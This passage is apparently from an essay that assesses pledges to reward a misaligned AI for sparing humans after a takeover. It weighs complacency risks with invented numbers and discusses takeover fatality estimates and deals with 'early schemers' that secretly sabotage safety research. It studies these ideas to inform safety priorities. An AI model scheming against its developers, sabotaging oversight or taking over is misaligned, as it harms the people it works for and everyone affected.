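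However, these experiments mostly tested members of the public who had read about geoengineering once and risked a few pence at most. A fairly small group of executives, officials, funders and researchers makes the decisions that could lead to a takeover. Some of them would gain a great deal from moving faster, so they have a motive to believe that a takeover would be survivable. They may also hear arguments for that belief for years. The climate experiments don't show how people in that position would react.

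A fallback can also reduce prevention even when people understand it correctly. In the economic model in *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), geoengineering lowers temperatures, which lowers the best carbon tax and raises emissions. Similarly, an official who cared only about people alive today and was convinced the deal would save many of them might reasonably spend less on preventing takeover. This would be a mistake if the deal was less likely to work than the official thought.

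Such a shift would be hard to detect even after it had happened. SRM360's *Facts and Myths*, a guide to solar geoengineering, points out that nobody can compare our world with one where people never discussed the fallback. Critics once feared that preparing for a warmer climate would distract people from cutting emissions, and nobody knows whether it did.

Studying a fallback can sometimes correct false hopes about it. *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the example of adding iron to the ocean so that it absorbs more carbon. After more than a dozen field experiments cast doubt on whether this worked, policymakers turned to other methods. Nobody can run a field trial of a simulation-based deal before a takeover, so false hopes about it may last longer.

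But researchers could easily test whether the idea makes people less careful. They could show one group only the title of Matolcsi's essay, a second group a balanced summary of it, and a third group a text about takeover that doesn't mention the deal, then ask everyone how much money they would move from other causes to preventing takeover. Ideally, the participants would include people who work at AI companies. If the climate results carry over, the summary would make little difference to the amount, but the title alone might lower it.

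## How does this work compare with other uses of the same effort?

Even if these deals made nobody careless, people who work on them could usually do other AI safety work instead. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) prioritizes estimating the risk of losing control of AI and verifying that a system works as specified. Progress on either could make a takeover less likely, while a simulation-based deal helps only after a takeover.

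### A multiplier on success

Habryka thinks trade between worlds gives people little reason to act differently today. In the discussion under Matolcsi's essay, he called it a "potential multiplier on our success" that doesn't change which outcomes are better.

Suppose a laboratory can choose between a cautious plan with a 50 per cent chance of solving alignment and a hasty one with a 40 per cent chance. A successful future is worth 100 points, or 110 if humanity trades with AIs in other worlds. The cautious and hasty plans are then worth 50 and 40 points without trade, and 55 and 44 with it, so the cautious plan is better either way. If humanity had no chance of solving alignment, it would also have nothing to trade.

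Habryka concluded that people should try to control as much of the future as they can, because that is what they will have to bargain with. Matolcsi largely agreed. He said that working out the details of these trades was probably not a top priority, and that gaining more bargaining chips was a good aim.

Greenblatt objected that more competent aliens might rescue some humans even if civilisations like ours always failed, so rescue wouldn't just multiply humanity's own success. But he thought this was even worse to depend on, and people here can do little about it because they can't make the aliens more competent.

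The multiplier argument is sound for someone who wants good futures to have as many resources as possible in total across all worlds. It is weaker for someone who cares especially about the people alive in this world. Suppose one plan has a 20 per cent risk of AI takeover, and half of humanity dies if it happens. A second plan has a 22 per cent risk, but only 40 per cent die, perhaps because the AI has a better reason to spare people. On average, 10 per cent of humanity dies under the first plan and 8.8 per cent under the second. Someone who only wants people alive today to survive should therefore choose the second plan, while someone who wants humanity to control the universe should choose the first.

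Habryka distrusts this way of counting survival. He joked that he could win any argument about how fast AI will advance by promising to fill the future with simulations in which it advanced slowly. Nearly everyone would then experience slow progress, whatever happened in base reality. But the deal doesn't depend on this way of counting because, as Greenblatt replied, it could save lives even if there is only one base reality and people care only about what happens there.

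In Matolcsi's version, rescue takes more resources when fewer worlds avoid takeover. Ordinary work to prevent takeover therefore also reduces the resources needed for rescue, as long as people in similar worlds are doing the same work.

### How values change the priority

A deal that gives up several planets to save one has little value to a total utilitarian, because the main disaster is losing the rest of the universe, and sparing Earth barely reduces that loss. Greenblatt thinks a misaligned takeover would be worse than human extinction in a pandemic. After a pandemic, he expects other primates or their close relatives would probably evolve into a new civilisation, and he would rather leave the future to them than to the AIs. Someone with these values should put nearly all their effort into preventing takeover.

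The one exception is an AI that would fill the universe with something horrible, a case discussed in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. Matolcsi suggests that survivors could offer such an AI a much larger reward if it bound itself not to do the worst things it wanted to do. Suppose it likes worlds full of suffering only 1 per cent more than worlds full of paperclips. It would then need only about 1 per cent more paperclips in total to give up the suffering, and a total utilitarian might consider that an excellent trade. But 1 per cent of a universe is far more than 10 planets, and survivors could offer that much only if success was fairly common.

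Matolcsi wants the deal because someone with more ordinary values may care most about their friends and children. But he would prefer a very long pause in building advanced AI, until a wiser and better coordinated generation could try again. A parent who would give up a galaxy for her children has an even stronger reason to stop an AI from threatening them at all.

The deal also can't prevent all the deaths that worry her. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published in September 2025, Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of humanity on average, with a 25 per cent chance of killing everyone. An AI might kill people to make its takeover easier, because it wanted them dead, or by expanding its industry until Earth became uninhabitable. He guesses that this expansion alone would kill about 30 per cent of people on average. A very weak motive to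 keep people alive could prevent most of the deaths from expansion, and a simulation-based deal might supply one, but the deal would do little about the other causes.

Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that the AI will have such a motive. His possible reasons include trades and simulations, as well as the AI's own preferences and aliens it might meet. A commenter under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* doubted that caring slightly would be enough. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, and an AI that likes humans a little might likewise prefer an extra galaxy. Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant that the AI was willing to give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources. The deal avoids the commenter's objection because it offers the AI more of what it already wants, as if someone promised the shopper extra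 peaches for buying an apple.

People who mainly want to save those alive today have other options. Greenblatt notes that failed takeover attempts could also kill many people, for example if a rogue AI started a pandemic. He says some measures could reduce these deaths even if they didn't stop a takeover in the long run. Stockpiles of good masks, for instance, would protect people whatever the AI believed about simulations, and would be useful in an ordinary pandemic.

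Greenblatt doesn't think moderate disagreement about the number of deaths should change anyone's plans much. Most people would have similar reasons to act whether they expected a takeover to kill 25 or 90 per cent of humanity. This is easiest to defend if they also care about the future that humanity would lose. If that future is worth ten times as much as the lives of everyone alive today, and is lost at either death toll, the higher toll makes a takeover only about 6 per cent worse. For someone who counts only present lives, the higher estimate makes preventing a takeover 3.6 times as valuable. That could change how they divide their time between AI and, say, malaria. It wouldn't make simulation-based deals a better use of that time than preventing takeover, unless those deals were a large part of the reason for the lower estimate.

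### What could wait?

The details of the scheme matter only if a civilisation survives to design it, and that civilisation could do so much better than anyone can today. It would have aligned AIs to help, and would know much more about how lucky it was to survive and what unaligned AIs tend to want. Matolcsi himself leaves how to reward AIs with unusual goals to people who will have more time to think about it.

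Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people can't leave every problem to aligned superintelligence. Superintelligence could solve some problems, but others will arrive before it can help, and some solutions are possible only if people start work before AI progress speeds up dramatically. Searching by hand for a new drug may achieve little if AI will soon search far faster. But people may need to agree to share power before then, because whoever has already won it may no longer want to share it.

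Very little of the work on simulation-based deals has to happen now. Anything people want an AI to know when it takes over has to be available by then, but Nelson and Matolcsi have already published the basic offer. A pledge made now might also keep people motivated to honor the deal after they stop being frightened, though Dai doubted that it would bind them.

Companies are also already making training choices that may affect how an AI responds to distant offers, and those choices can't wait. For now, it's probably sensible to ask companies not to train AIs to listen to simulators, since doing so could backfire.

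The most useful early work may be on sharing power rather than on simulations. Matolcsi's plan depends on a future in which people with different values can spend some resources as they choose. A single ruler who didn't care about other worlds could stop all the payments, however many people had pledged to make them. Work on sharing power could therefore help the deal more than another pledge would, and it would still be valuable if no AI ever took the deal seriously.

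### Deals with present-day AIs

People can also bargain with AIs that are not yet strong enough to take over. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* is about AIs that secretly conspire against their developers. Shlegeris, a co-author, explains in *Linkpost* (2025) that an AI powerful enough to take over would probably refuse to bargain. A weaker one might have no better option than to accept payment for revealing its misalignment and cooperating.

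*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends deals that people can complete and verify soon, without asking the AI to trust a promise about the distant future. For example, a developer could pay an AI to point out where copies of it had sabotaged safety research. The developer could then check the work and use what it learned to prevent more sabotage. If the AI rejected the offer, the developer could change the terms and try again. Even these deals have to be better than other uses of the same money and computing power, such as running more copies of an AI that the developer already trusts.

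The two kinds of bargain may require an AI to reason in opposite ways. The *Taxonomy* argues that an AI considering a developer's offer should set aside the possibility that someone is simulating it after the struggle for power is over, because it could then do little to improve its situation. Under Matolcsi's terms, it could do a lot in that case, because it could earn planets by sparing people. An AI that learned to ignore the possibility might be easier for its developers to bargain with but unresponsive to the survivors' offer.

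Deals with present-day AIs might fail too, but people would often find out in time to respond. These deals can also make a takeover less likely, which both the total utilitarian and the worried parent want. Anyone interested in bargaining with AIs should probably start with them.

### A pledge with invented numbers

Some invented numbers show how little complacency it would take to make a pledge harmful. Suppose the risk of takeover is 20 per cent, half of humanity would die in a takeover, and one pledge raises each person's chance of surviving a takeover by 1 in 10,000. The expected gain is 0.2 × 0.0001 = 0.00002 of humanity, or about 160,000 lives out of 8 billion.

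Now suppose the pledge also makes some people complacent, and this raises the 20 per cent risk of takeover by a fraction x of its original value. The risk goes up by 0.2x, and half of humanity dies in a takeover, so the expected loss is 0.1x of humanity. The pledge loses more lives than it saves if 0.1x is greater than 0.00002, meaning x is above 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. That would raise the risk from 20 per cent to 20.004 per cent.

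It wouldn't take much to cause this. Suppose 1,000 people work on preventing takeover and together have cut the risk from 40 to 20 per cent, with each contributing equally. If one of them quit, the risk would rise by 0.02 percentage points, or a thousandth of its current level. If the pledge reassured her and she cut her work from five days a week to four, the risk would rise by a 5,000th, which would cancel the whole benefit.

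The threshold is even lower if we count the future that humanity loses in a takeover. Let F be the value of that future, measured so that the lives of everyone alive today are worth 1. An extra takeover now costs 0.5 + F instead of 0.5. The pledge does more harm than good if

x > 0.0001 / (0.5 + F).

The risk of takeover cancels out of this formula because a higher risk increases the pledge's benefit and the harm from complacency by the same factor.

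| Value of the lost future (F) | Largest rise in takeover risk before the pledge does net harm |
| --- | --- |
| Not counted | 1 in 5,000 |
| Equal to everyone alive today | 1 in 15,000 |
| 10 times everyone alive today | 1 in 105,000 |
| 1,000 times everyone alive today | About 1 in 10 million |

These figures assume humanity loses the same future whether or not the AI spares people on Earth. That is nearly true under Matolcsi's terms, which leave people one planet for at least a billion years. A total utilitarian who thinks the reachable stars could support vast numbers of happy people would use a much larger F than any in the table.

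The assumed benefit is also generous. Greenblatt guesses there is only a 15 per cent chance that the AI has no motive at all to keep people alive. If a new pledge matters only then, raising the average chance of survival by 1 in 10,000 would require it to save everyone who would otherwise have died, in at least one in 750 of those cases. That is a lot to expect from one pledge when others have already published similar ones.

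But nobody knows that x is positive. Reading about geoengineering made some people more worried about the climate. If a pledge similarly made people more worried about takeover, it might reduce the risk slightly, and then it would be worth making even if no AI read it. The climate experiments were far too small to detect a change of 1 in 5,000 in either direction, though. The calculation can't settle whether a pledge is worthwhile, but it shows that people's reactions to a pledge could easily matter more than an AI's.

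### Applying this to the four kinds of effort

In this example, the time spent writing a pledge hardly matters. If each of the 1,000 people has a 20-year career, one person's afternoon is about a 10,000th of that career. Taking it away from prevention would lead to about 80 more deaths on average, compared with the 160,000 lives the pledge is supposed to save. The author should therefore worry mainly about how people will react. She can say plainly that the deal may fail and that billions could die anyway, give the pledge a sober title, and publish it where people are unlikely to mistake it for a safety plan.

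Studying the theory takes much more time. If one of the 1,000 spent her whole career on it, the extra risk of takeover would cause about 800,000 deaths on average. To make up for this, her work would have to raise everyone's chance of surviving a takeover by about 1 in 2,000, five times as much as the pledge. If the lost future is worth ten times everyone alive today, the required increase is about 1 in 95. If it is worth 1,000 times as much, even a guarantee that nobody would die in a takeover wouldn't be enough.

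A philosopher who has spent years on self-locating uncertainty would probably do less to prevent takeover than the average person in the example, so she would give up less by studying these deals. Her work might also help people understand blackmail or predict how AIs will reason. This is a reasonable case for having a few specialists study these deals, but not for moving engineers away from AI safety. The work may also harm researchers' mental health. Critch says a few people have told him that thinking about acausal trade harmed the mental health of people they know.

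A binding commitment is worth making only if its benefit beyond that of a pledge outweighs the harm it could do in worlds where humanity succeeds. Suppose it doubles the pledge's benefit by saving another 0.00002 of humanity on average. Suppose also that the future that would be lost is worth ten times everyone alive today, and that a blackmailer who exploited the commitment could take a tenth of it. If humanity has an 80 per cent chance of success, the commitment does more harm than good when the chance of such blackmail in those worlds is above 1 in 40,000. Nobody understands acausal bargaining well enough to rule out a chance that high. People who survive can still make a commitment later if they find a safe way, so there is little reason to make one now.

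Relying on the deal when setting strategy puts the most lives at risk. Suppose a laboratory believes the deal will reduce the share of people who die in a takeover from 50 to 40 per cent. If it counts only these deaths, it could accept a takeover risk of 25 per cent instead of 20, because one-tenth of humanity would die on average in both cases. If the deal didn't work, the average would rise to 12.5 per cent, or by 200 million deaths. A laboratory that valued the lost future at ten times the lives of everyone alive today could accept a risk of only about 20.2 per cent, even if it was certain that the deal would work.
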